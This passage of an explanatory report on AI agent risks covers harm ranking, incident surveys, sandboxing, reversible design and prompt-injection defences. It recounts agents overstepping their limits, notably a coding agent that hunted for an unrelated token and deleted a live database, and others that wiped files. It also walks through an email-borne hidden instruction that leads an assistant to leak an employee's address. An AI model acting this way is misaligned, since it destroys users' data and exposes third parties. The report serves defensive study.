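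Small differences in the table, such as the one between the first two rows, mean little because estimates of rare failures can easily be wrong by more than a factor of two. If wipes were half as likely as the table assumes, their cost without a backup would be 25 cents, and wrong bookings would rank higher. But a reliable backup would cut the cost of wipes a hundredfold, however often they happen.

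### Limiting the worst case

In the table, the misdirected savings have half the average loss of the wrong bookings, but few people with savings would consider them half as important. The average of 20 cents per task comes from one user losing $200,000 in a million tasks. The calculation treats that loss as equal to 10,000 losses of $20. Most people can absorb a $20 loss many times over, but someone who loses their savings may also lose their home.

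The chance of such an event is also the hardest to measure. If a developer runs 10,000 test tasks and sees no misdirected transfer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At $200,000 per transfer, the expected loss would then be $60 per task, or 300 times the figure in the table. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that the worst behaviour evaluators find in tests gives only a lower bound on the worst harm a model could do.

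Averages also leave out timing. A faulty update or a successful hidden instruction can harm thousands of users in one afternoon, and a developer that has set aside only the average cost of compensation could go bankrupt.

Before ranking any risks, the developer therefore needs to limit the harm that any single failure could do, however unlikely, to what the people affected could bear. If the agent can reach only an account holding $200, a misdirected transfer can lose at most $200. This cap is more dependable than any estimate because the developer doesn't have to know how likely the transfer is. Some losses, such as the exposure of a friend's medical history, can't sensibly be priced, so the developer needs to withhold the permission that would make them possible. The Australian guidance similarly tells organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency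 gains" until security practices mature.

### What incident counts can and can't show

Better estimates of likelihood would have to come from experience, and EMA's survey may be a source. In it, 65% of respondents said an AI agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. According to TechInformed, 29% of all respondents reported a measurable impact on the organisation and 36% reported a near miss.

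EMA prepared the research for Cequence Security, which sells software for controlling agents. In *Agents Without Guardrails*, Dasher (2026), Cequence's head of marketing, writes that the numbers "should change how security teams think about agentic AI" and ends by recommending a Cequence product. The numbers may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to check what was measured. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, the sample included only organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were already deploying or evaluating agents, so the 65% does not apply to enterprises in general. TechInformed notes that EMA also did not break the impacts down by type or severity, so an agent that opened the wrong folder could count towards the 65% in the same way as one that exposed customers' records.

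The larger problem for setting priorities is that EMA counted organisations, not tasks, so a company answers yes whether its agents acted out of scope once or every day. The 65% share would fit a rate of roughly one out-of-scope action in 950 tasks if every company had run 1,000 agent tasks, or about one in 95,000 if every company had run 100,000. (Both figures solve 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.65 and assume that all companies are alike.) The share may also be too low. 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days, so some of the third who knew of no out-of-scope action may have missed one.

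Other surveys give higher figures for differently worded questions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their permissions. DIGIT reports a survey by the software company Gravitee in which 88% of companies had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy breach by an agent. Breaches are more serious than minor oversteps and should be rarer, so much of the 88% probably comes from companies that only suspected one.

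Halamish and Tokarev (2026), of the data security firm Cyera, counted events instead of companies in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with an AI model and reviewed the results by hand. They kept 344 cases in which agents had done damage relevant to companies, 188 of them without an outside attacker.

One of their sources was the OECD's incident tracking, and an entry from after their study period shows why they had to do so much sorting. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that describes agents speeding up attacks on companies' software. The same database can include both agents that criminals use as weapons and agents that harm their own users, which are different problems.

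The final count has problems too. Halamish and Tokarev's three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which makes 218, not 188 or 344. They describe the 188 in one place as direct harm without an attacker and in another as cases that involved companies' live systems. Their examples include stranded robotaxis and a database of a retailer's chatbot records that was exposed, apparently because of how someone configured the storage. They also list three separate runaway loops that each ran up a bill of $47,000, so they may have counted one story more than once. Cyera also has a commercial interest. In *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), it presents its writing on such incidents as part of the launch of a product called Agent Guardian.

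The collection is more useful as evidence of which harms occur. Of the 137 cases that Halamish and Tokarev class as real-world damage, 65 involved deleted data or code, 30 service disruptions, 23 hidden errors such as fabricated records, and 19 financial losses. Coding agents caused most of the deletions. This is good evidence that destructive mistakes are a real problem for programmers, but it shows little about agents that manage a family's email. Public records also over-represent dramatic events. They tend to miss minor errors such as wrong restaurant bookings, and they can't include leaks that nobody notices. Halamish and Tokarev believe that leaks and excessive access are heavily under-reported.

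They found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. If use grew faster than cases, agents became safer per task even as the total climbed. Developers usually know how many tasks their agents perform, but they have so far shared little, judging by the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. A useful disclosure would give failures per 100,000 tasks, including near misses, separated by severity and type of agent. Until such figures exist, developers can use public incidents to help estimate loss and reversibility, but they have to estimate likelihood from their own tests and logs.

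### Official lists of causes

The US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May. The agencies divide the risks of agents into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario:

| Category | The agencies' scenario | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits a purchasing agent's broad access | Altered contracts and unauthorised payments |
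| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permission checks from start-up, so a compromised add-on can reach customer accounts | Leaked data and financial manipulation |
| Behaviour | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both | Destroyed records |
| Structural | Several agents accept one another's invented results, and one then picks a malicious tool | False information, leaked data and failing systems |
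| Accountability | A chain of agents makes an error in a payment or record, and nobody can tell which one caused it | An error that is hard to trace |

These categories are mostly causes, whereas the scoring procedure ranks harms, so developers can use the two together. A database may be deleted because an agent had access it didn't need, nobody rechecked that access, and the agent took a shortcut. By ranking the harms, the developer learns that deletion deserves attention, and can then use the agencies' list to look for the causes. Accountability fits least well, because a missing record rarely hurts anyone by itself but makes other harms worse by delaying their discovery. Deleting a log therefore deserves a worse score than the log's own value would suggest, and the agencies recommend holding any request to delete one until a person has approved it.

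The agencies do not estimate how often any of these failures happens or say which to tackle first. Their overall advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". That is reasonable for the governments and critical infrastructure operators they were writing for, but it would rule out connecting an agent to an ordinary person's mailbox. A company that makes consumer agents needs to know what would make that connection acceptable.

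Bengio and colleagues come closer to answering this. They call reliability and security concerns "leading bottlenecks to adoption", a stronger claim than the mixed evidence on adoption supports. Their research priorities for agents in the economy include sandboxes, defences against prompt injection, live monitoring with the ability to intervene, and tests that better predict reliability in real use. A companion report pairs ten hazards with ten principles. For example, it pairs the hazard of agents acquiring powers they don't need with least privilege (the rule that an agent gets only the permissions its present task needs), and the hazard of actions that nobody can stop with interruptibility.

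The companion report drew its hazards partly from the agencies' guidance, so the overlap between the two is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. The report also doesn't rank the hazards. Both documents give a lot of space to failures that spread between agents, which matter to a company running dozens of agents but much less to someone whose only agent books restaurants.

### Five harms to reduce first

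The scores and the incident evidence support reducing five kinds of harm first when a developer is about to give an agent access to people's files, messages and money.

Destructive mistakes belong in the group because they can do a lot of damage and developers can make them reversible with little effort, as the mailbox example shows. Deletions are also the largest category in Cyera's collection, at least for coding agents.

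Hijacking by hidden instructions needs early attention even if it almost never happens in ordinary use. An attacker chooses when to attack and can repeat a successful trick against every user of the same agent, so the failure rate in last month's logs is a poor predictor of next month's. A hijacked agent could do any harm its permissions allow.

Data leaks are hard to reverse and hard to detect, since people may never learn that a stranger has read their private letters. The low number of known cases (22 in Cyera's collection) is therefore weak evidence that leaks are rare. Leaks also harm people who never chose to use an agent, such as those who have written to the user.

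Out-of-scope actions are often minor, but EMA's survey suggests that many companies are familiar with them. They can affect people who had no say in them, such as the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list. They can also discourage users from delegating even when the result is good, as the students' delegation regret showed.

Unauthorised spending is the easiest of the five risks to measure and cap, so developers can make early progress on it. Users can usually see the loss on a statement and trace it to the agent. Many people also say in surveys that they are uneasy about letting an agent use their card. This is no reason to neglect leaks, which are harder to see.

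These harms overlap, since a hijacked agent may leak data, delete files and spend money within a minute. Listing them helps developers plan their work, but adding up their estimated costs would count some losses twice.

Wrong bookings are not on the list, even though they cost almost as much as wiped mailboxes in the example. Customers notice a wrong booking at once and may switch to a competitor, so developers already have a commercial reason to fix these errors. Leaving them out is a judgement about where safety work adds most, and developers should still fix booking errors if their own figures show that they are very costly.

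### Harms too extreme for the same list

A critic could object that these priorities leave out the worst things agents might do. Criminals could use them to attack hospitals or help design a biological weapon, and highly capable agents might escape human control. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse of their models. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that models from several laboratories got out of their test environments or into other organisations' systems in summer 2026. Even the companion report's ten hazards leave out agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue the wrong goals, as the report acknowledges.

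The objection is right about the stakes, but putting these dangers into the same table would not help, because nobody can measure their probability and the order of the whole list would depend on a guess. Suppose one task in a billion contributed to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The average cost would be $1,000 per task, which would outweigh everything else in the table. If the chance were one in ten trillion, the average would be 10 cents, and the catastrophe would rank below wrong bookings.

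Developers can't rely on incidents to show them which risks to reduce first. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early precautions may prove unnecessary but waiting for clear evidence can mean acting too late. Developers therefore need to prioritize extreme harms separately and set limits in advance. For example, they might decide not to release a model that shows a certain dangerous ability until specified protections work. They can then rank frequent harms by the average damage each causes. Which harms a company can reduce also depends on its role. A small company that builds a travel agent on someone else's model can cap the agent's spending, but has little influence over whether the model could help a terrorist. The company that trains the model has to address both frequent and extreme harms.

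With separate lists, a developer under pressure may keep moving staff from extreme harms to problems like lost files and unexpected charges, because customers complain about those and not about catastrophes that haven't happened. The developer can guard against this by setting the staffing and release conditions for extreme harms in advance.

Some protections, such as tight permissions and a reliable way to stop an agent, serve both purposes, but they still need testing against the harder case. A sandbox that contains a careless agent may not contain one that is trying to escape, and approval prompts offer no protection when the person approving each step is the criminal.

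## Limiting what an agent can reach and making its actions reversible

Developers can limit destructive mistakes by keeping valuable data out of an agent's reach and making its actions reversible. Neither protection worked on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent made by Anysphere and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the live database and, it seemed, the backups.

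### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. Without asking, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which the hosting provider Railway keeps a database. Deleting it required an API token, a long password that lets a program give commands to another company's service. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the agent used it to send a single request to delete the volume, which held the live data. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

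Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway agrees on the main points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for the company that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. Press reports seem to disagree about this token. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* calls it a "root API token", meaning one with unlimited powers, while Crane calls it a token for managing domains. Both descriptions fit, because PocketOS created the token to manage domains but it allowed every other action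 too.

Press reports also confused the companies' roles. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, described Cursor as Railway's editor. Anysphere supplied the Cursor agent, Anthropic the model and Railway the hosting, and each could have prevented a different part of the accident.

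The data survived, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, about two days after the deletion. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the agent's request had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Neither says which copy Railway used. On Saturday morning, though, the surviving data was little help to PocketOS, which couldn't see or restore it.

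Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession", a text the model generated when Crane asked for an explanation. According to the text, the model had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The text also listed the rules the model had broken. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can generate a plausible explanation of almost anything. It does show that written rules guarantee little. The rule quoted there from the agent's standing instructions prohibited destructive commands in Git, which programmers use to store versions of their files, and did not mention databases. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the services an agent uses must provide the protection.

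### Which measures would have stopped the deletion

| What went wrong | Measure | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found a token in an unrelated file | Keep credentials out of files the agent can read | Stops the deletion |
| The token still worked long after its creation | Short-lived credentials | Stops it, unless the token is fresh |
| A token for domains could delete data | Least privilege | Stops it |
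| A test job reached live data | Separate accounts for test and live systems | Stops it if no live credential is within reach |
| The agent could contact Railway | Sandbox with restricted network access | Stops it only if the job doesn't need Railway |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | Delayed deletion | Gives the customer time to reverse it |
| The backups were on the same volume | Snapshots or backups the agent can't reach | Limits the loss to changes since the last copy |

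Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have followed least privilege. Crane says nobody could restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including a single-project token that customers can limit to one environment, and says "the right scope existed" but the token creation steps didn't make it obvious which one to pick.

Abdelwahab seems to be right that narrower tokens existed, but they may not have been narrow enough. A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted live data. But PocketOS wanted to manage domains, presumably those of its live service, and a token for the live environment might still have been able to delete the live volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Apart from a login route for outside apps, Abdelwahab mentions no token that limits the kinds of action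 allowed. Crane's demand for tokens that limit operations is therefore reasonable, even if the complaint about environments was wrong.

Railway recommends that agents connect through a server it built for them, which issues short-lived tokens, leaves none on disk and lets the user choose which projects to share. An agent that connects this way may also have a command line, with which it can search the disk for an older, more powerful token, as the PocketOS agent did. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in saying that because the server offers only a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The server limits what such an agent can reach only after someone has found and cancelled the old tokens.

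Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's internal incident log, in which an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic also lists cases where an agent mistakes a shared resource for one that exists only for testing. Both mistakes happened at PocketOS within a few seconds. A developer should therefore assume that an agent will use any credential it can read, whatever the credential was for.

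### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

The evidence for the most widely reported deletion of the autumn is much weaker. On 25 September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The claim came from a Reddit post that the site no longer shows. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something") both retell TechRadar's report, so all three articles rest on one developer's account, which may not be right in every detail.

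InternetUA gives the fullest account of the incident. The developer asked the agent to copy some files, then repair and test the copies without touching the originals. The test area contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another place on the disk. When the agent cleaned up the test area, it followed the junctions into the working files. It deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete. It also destroyed the stored contents of the project's Git repository, which was on the same computer. The agent reported the damage as soon as it had finished, so the developer found out promptly but had nothing to restore from.

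Using real copies instead of junctions would have prevented the loss, as would putting the test area on a separate disk with no route back to the originals. If the developer had kept a copy of the repository on another company's servers, any work already uploaded would have survived. Many Reddit users pointed this out.

Similar reports have appeared for at least a year. Willison (2025) quotes a clean-up command from Claude Code that named three project folders and then, by mistake, the user's home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup. People outside software have lost files too. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, to tidy his wife's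 desktop and gave it permission to remove only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has a reason to collect such stories, but this one shows that telling an agent to delete only certain files does not technically prevent it from deleting others.

Recovering deleted files from the disk is a poor substitute for protecting them. In the forum thread *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a commenter warns a user who had lost a whole drive that recovery tools rarely work on solid-state drives, which most new laptops have. These drives clear the space that deleted files occupied.

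### What a sandbox restricts, and what it costs

A sandbox works without anyone judging whether a command is sensible. The operating system checks each attempt to open a file or contact another computer and refuses those outside the limits. By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can change files only in the project folder and a temporary folder. Network traffic has to pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests only to approved domains. The limits also apply to any programs the command starts, so an agent can't avoid them by putting a deletion inside a script.

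Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox must restrict both network access and file access. An agent with free network access could send a private key to a stranger, and one that could change any file could escape the sandbox by altering files that other programs run. Anthropic also found that sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84% in its internal use.

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new ability needs configuring. A programmer may have to list extra folders for one tool and extra domains for another, and Linux users have to install additional packages. Some tools don't work inside the sandbox at all, which tempts users to exempt them. An exempted tool runs with the user's full access, so if it executes a file that the agent can edit, the agent can use that tool to escape the sandbox.

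The defaults in Claude Code also leave several gaps, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation:

- The sandbox is off until the user turns it on.
- It does not run on native Windows, so it could not have helped a developer working there, as the September one may have been.
- If a required component is missing, commands run without a sandbox unless the user has chosen a stricter setting.
- It covers commands, but not the agent's own file tools or its connections to other services. A user who wants everything behind one boundary has to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.
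- It restricts changes to files more tightly than reading them, so users have to block access to their home folder or credentials separately.

Users of OpenAI's Codex have reported deletions too. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one person writes that a friend's Documents folder on a Mac emptied on the day the friend first used Codex, although the session did not have full access. Nobody has verified this. If Codex did delete the files, either the access limit failed or the folder was in the area where Codex was allowed to work, which a sandbox does not protect.

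A sandbox also can't protect an account that the agent is allowed to use. If PocketOS had used a sandbox like Claude Code's, and its developers had managed their hosting through the agent, they would have approved Railway's domain long before April. The request to delete the database would have gone to an approved address with a valid token, and a proxy that checks only the address would have let it through. For the same reason, a sandbox that permits connections to a mail service lets through a request to delete the mailbox as well as a request to read a message.

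Protecting the account requires a check on what each request would do. Anthropic built one for the version of Claude Code that it hosts on its servers. The user's GitHub credential stays outside the sandbox, so an agent that searched the sandbox would not find it. The agent instead gets a limited credential that only Anthropic's proxy accepts. When the agent uploads code, the proxy checks that the upload is going to the permitted branch, attaches the user's credential and passes the request on. Developers can build a similar proxy for email that creates drafts but refuses to send them. Such a proxy takes more work than a list of domains, because someone has to write rules for each service.

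### Preview, draft, commit, log and undo

An agent has to be able to change something or it is no use, so developers also need to make the permitted changes reversible. A reversible design divides an action into five parts. For a clean-up of old files, they would be:

1. **Preview.** The agent lists what it would delete, and deletes nothing.
2. **Draft.** It moves those files to a holding folder, where the user can inspect them.
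3. **Commit.** A separate step makes the deletion final, using the exact list from the preview.
4. **Log.** The program around the model records each change and what was there before, in a place the agent can't edit.
5. **Undo.** Until the commit, the user can put everything back with one command.

A preview could have exposed the September mistake, since the developer expected about 7,300 deletions and would have seen 55,550. The commit has to reuse the preview's list because a fresh search might find different files. Railway's dashboard similarly collects changes to a customer's setup, shows the differences and applies nothing until the user presses a button.

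The dashboard also delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the route that the PocketOS agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay to that route for volumes and their backups. Abdelwahab summarises the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Delay suits agents because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a request carefully beforehand. Crane had asked for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself and suggested email as one way to deliver it, but an agent with access to the user's mailbox could complete an email confirmation.

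Delaying deletion has weaknesses. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, but if the agent had deleted a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours would have run out on Sunday afternoon, before anyone came back to work. The agent must also lack permission to shorten the delay or empty the bin, or it could make the deletion permanent itself. Some deletions should be immediate, such as when a user removes a private document that the agent published by accident.

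An undo feature also works only for the kinds of damage its designers had in mind. In May 2026, docrocket-mad asked for help on Railway's forum, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a command erased the tables inside a live database. The volume was intact, so the safeguards that had saved PocketOS did not apply, and a helper replied that Railway could do nothing without backups that the customer had set up. The customer, who had read Railway's blog post, replied that the post implied more protection than there was. The thread doesn't show whether an agent ran the command, but any agent with access to a database could run the same one.

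### Backups the agent can't reach

A backup protects against more kinds of mistake than an undo button does, provided that the agent can't delete the backup too. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for users of the Postgres database, describes three kinds of protection. Snapshots capture the whole volume on a schedule, and Railway keeps daily ones for six days. Continuous archiving lets the customer return to any moment in roughly the past four weeks, which would have solved docrocket-mad's problem if someone had switched it on earlier. A dump is a separate file of the data that the customer can store anywhere. The guide still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and only dumps kept elsewhere survive the deletion of the volume or project.

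Dumps are cheap to store. At Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte per month, thirty daily copies of a 20 GB dump would cost about $9 a month (600 GB × $0.015). Where they are stored matters more than the price. The guide suggests storing them at Railway or with another company. Another company is safer if an agent might find a token like PocketOS's, which covered its entire account. The agent's computer should not hold the password for that storage.

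Railway advises customers to practise a restore and record how long it took and how old the copy was. If the copy is a day old and the restore takes three hours, a customer could lose up to a day's work after a deletion and wait three hours to recover the rest. On Railway, restoring an earlier snapshot also removes any newer ones, so someone who goes back too far may lose the snapshot they needed. Continuous archiving avoids this by building the restored database beside the existing one, so the customer can compare the two before switching.

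At home, the equivalent is a cloud folder with version history or an external drive that stays unplugged while the agent works, because the agent can delete files on a connected drive.

### When there is nothing to undo

Users cannot recall an email once the recipient has it. Holding each message for a few minutes before sending gives the user a chance to cancel it. After that, the best available response is a compensating action, a new action that reduces the harm without removing it, such as sending a correction, cancelling a booking or apologising.

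How well a disclosure can be reversed depends on what the agent disclosed. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computer cluster. The owner of a leaked token can cancel it, which makes it useless, and create another. A medical history can't be replaced this way. The user can ask the recipient to delete it, but has to take their word that they did.

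PocketOS needed compensating actions even though it got its data back. While Crane was working from the three-month-old copy, the restored database was out of sync with the payment system, which kept billing newer customers who were missing from the database. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. The later recovery probably shortened that, but it came too late to prevent the disruption to the rental companies on Saturday morning.

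### Giving an agent less private data

Nobody can reverse a disclosure, so the most dependable way to protect private data is not to give it to the agent. This practice, called data minimisation, applies least privilege to reading. Reading may be the riskiest permission to grant on a mailbox or a folder of medical letters, but developers often treat it as harmless because it changes nothing. The default settings of Claude Code's sandbox reflect that view.

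A developer can let users share selected folders or messages instead of an entire account. If someone wants help with a trip, the agent needs the airline and hotel confirmations, and a program can fetch those two messages without giving the model access to the rest of the inbox. However, the agent will miss things, such as a friend's email that mentions a change of dates, and the user may blame the agent for a mistake caused by narrow permissions. The agent can reduce this problem by telling the user which folders it searched.

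Developers can limit what a browsing agent can reach by giving it a browser in which nobody is signed in. An agent comparing train times there sees only public pages and can't post, buy or change a password under the user's name, but it also can't see the user's discount card or past orders. A sensible default is for the agent to browse signed out. When a task needs an account, the user signs in to that one site, and the browser discards the login after the task.

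Developers should also limit what an agent remembers. A bank statement that the agent opened at the start of a task is still in its record when it writes an email at the end, so details from the statement could end up in the email. Splitting the work into separate tasks with fresh records prevents this. Many agents also keep notes between tasks. These notes can save time, for example by recording that the user prefers aisle seats, but a note about why the user visited a clinic creates a risk that lasts for years. Users should be able to see and erase these notes, and the developer should delete the working record after a fixed period.

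That last rule conflicts with keeping a log, which the developer needs if a customer discovers in June that an agent deleted something in April. The log doesn't have to store the text of the message. A record that the agent moved message 4,127 to the bin at 10:15 is enough to reverse the action while the message still exists. Backups also conflict with deletion, because a message the user permanently erased may remain in last month's backup until that backup expires.

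### A permission table for an email assistant

The table shows how these measures could apply to an assistant that sorts a self-employed person's mail, drafts replies and notes appointments. The time periods are examples that a developer could vary.

| Action | Permission | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages | Folders the user selects, last 90 days | No undo for a leak |
| Read password resets and security codes | None; a filter removes them first | User changes the password |
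| Open attachments | Only those the task needs | No undo for a leak |
| Label or archive | Allowed | Log restores the old labels |
| Delete | Move to the bin, but not empty it | User restores within 30 days |
| Write a draft | Allowed | User discards it |
| Send or forward | User sees text and recipients, then sends | Short hold, then a correction |
| Create filters or forwarding rules, change settings | None | Not applicable |
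| Add to the calendar | Private entries only, no invitations | User removes the entry |
| Browse the web | Signed out, on sites the user has listed | Log shows the pages visited |
| Remember between tasks | Preferences the user can see | User erases them |

The ban on reading password-reset emails protects the user's other accounts. The assistant can't create forwarding rules because a single one would keep leaking mail long after the task ended. Restricting web access helps even if the assistant can't send email, since hidden instructions could cause it to disclose a message by putting the text into a web address it opens.

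A mail service may not offer permissions this fine-grained. If one permission covers both drafting and sending, the developer has to put a proxy between the agent and the service, as Anthropic did for GitHub. An instruction to the model not to send would be no stronger than the rules PocketOS relied on. When a task such as finding a three-year-old invoice needs more access, the user can grant it for that task and let it expire.

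If an agent with these permissions misfiled messages or wrote terrible drafts, the user would lose only a few minutes. The agent could still leave an urgent letter out of its summary, and the user might not find out until the deadline had passed.

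## Protecting an agent from instructions hidden in web pages and messages

The permissions in the email assistant's table limit both the damage from its own mistakes and what a stranger can make it do. Anyone who has the user's address can put text in the inbox, and the language model behind the assistant cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow.

### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

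When a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's mail, the harness combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the messages into one text. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the user's words more authority than a message's. But the marks are part of the same text, so they make it more likely that the model will follow the developer and user rather than a message, but can't guarantee it.

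In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C compares the problem with SQL injection, an older one in which a visitor types part of a database command into a form on a website and an insecure site runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and that calculation handles instructions and quoted text in the same way.

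David C therefore prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its special powers on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so developers can only make the trick less likely and less damaging.

Developers can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction outside the user's request, because users often want an agent to follow such instructions. A user may ask it to format a report the way a colleague's email describes, or to install a program using the steps on a web page. The same sentence in the same email can be an instruction the user wants followed or an attack, depending on what the user asked for.

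Indirect attacks reach an agent through emails, web pages and files, whereas in a direct attack the user tries to override the developer's rules. Developers publish scores for both, but the indirect score matters more for an agent that reads email from strangers. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that this OpenAI model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones.

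### One email, from inbox to leak

Suppose the assistant has broader permissions than the table allows, and can read the whole mailbox, open any web page and send messages without asking. An email arrives that appears to follow up on last week's meeting about a restructuring. After listing some ordinary chores, it says the recipient's assistant is authorized to look up a new employee's name and address and submit them to a compliance system at a web address given in the email. Outside researchers used an email like this against ChatGPT and reported it to OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints most of it.

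The user hasn't opened the email, and asks the assistant to search the day's mail for anything about the process for new employees. The harness adds the email to the record with the others. The model then searches the mailbox for the employee's details, which looks reasonable given the question. Next it opens the supplied web address with the employee's name and home address in it, so whoever runs the site now has both. The site returns a message that validation is complete, and the user gets a useful summary of the mail.

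The attack on ChatGPT worked half the time in testing when the user made a similar request. Nothing in the email looked like a computer attack. OpenAI compares such messages to social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on office staff, and considers them the most effective kind of prompt injection in the real world.

The leak could happen only because a stranger's text reached the model, and the model had access to private data and a way to send it out. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic notes that the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an attacker could extract data without any action by the user.

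### Training the model and screening what it reads

The most direct defence is to make the model harder to fool. In adversarial training, developers generate many attacks and train the model to continue the user's task despite them. OpenAI generates the attacks with another model, GPT-Red, which it rewarded for finding ones that work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks. The attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants under stated test conditions, therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

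Training a model to resist hidden instructions protects users in every mailbox and on every website, without adding prompts for them to click through. But training only makes the model more likely to resist, and presumably works better against attacks that resemble those in training. The model may be much less likely to resist an approach that GPT-Red never tried.

A developer can also have a separate program inspect incoming text and hold back anything suspicious. This works with any model and stops crude attacks with little effort. According to OpenAI, such filters usually miss fully developed attacks like the restructuring email, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. A filter strict enough to catch that email would probably also hold back real messages from the personnel department. David C is particularly wary of filters that look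 for known phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

Marking untrusted text is a milder measure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to separate such text from instructions, along with a detector called Prompt Shields. David C thinks even simple tags around outside content can help. But the model may ignore these marks, just as it may ignore the labels that harnesses already use.

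Screening is also useful even if it misses the first attack. Attackers usually need several tries to refine a message, and their early versions often make an agent attempt something it has no permission to do. David C recommends logging these failed actions and responding to them. A sudden rise in refused requests may be the best early warning of an attack for a company watching thousands of agents, but someone running a single agent at home would hardly notice one.

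### Controlling where data can go

No filter will recognise every lie, so OpenAI also looks at the two things an attacker needs, a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). In the restructuring attack, the source is the email and the sink is the agent's ability to open a web address, because the address can carry private data out.

ChatGPT has a safeguard called Safe Url that tries to detect when something the assistant learned in a conversation is about to reach a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applies the same check to page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches in its research tool. Because the check examines outgoing data, an attacker can't get past it just by writing a more persuasive email.

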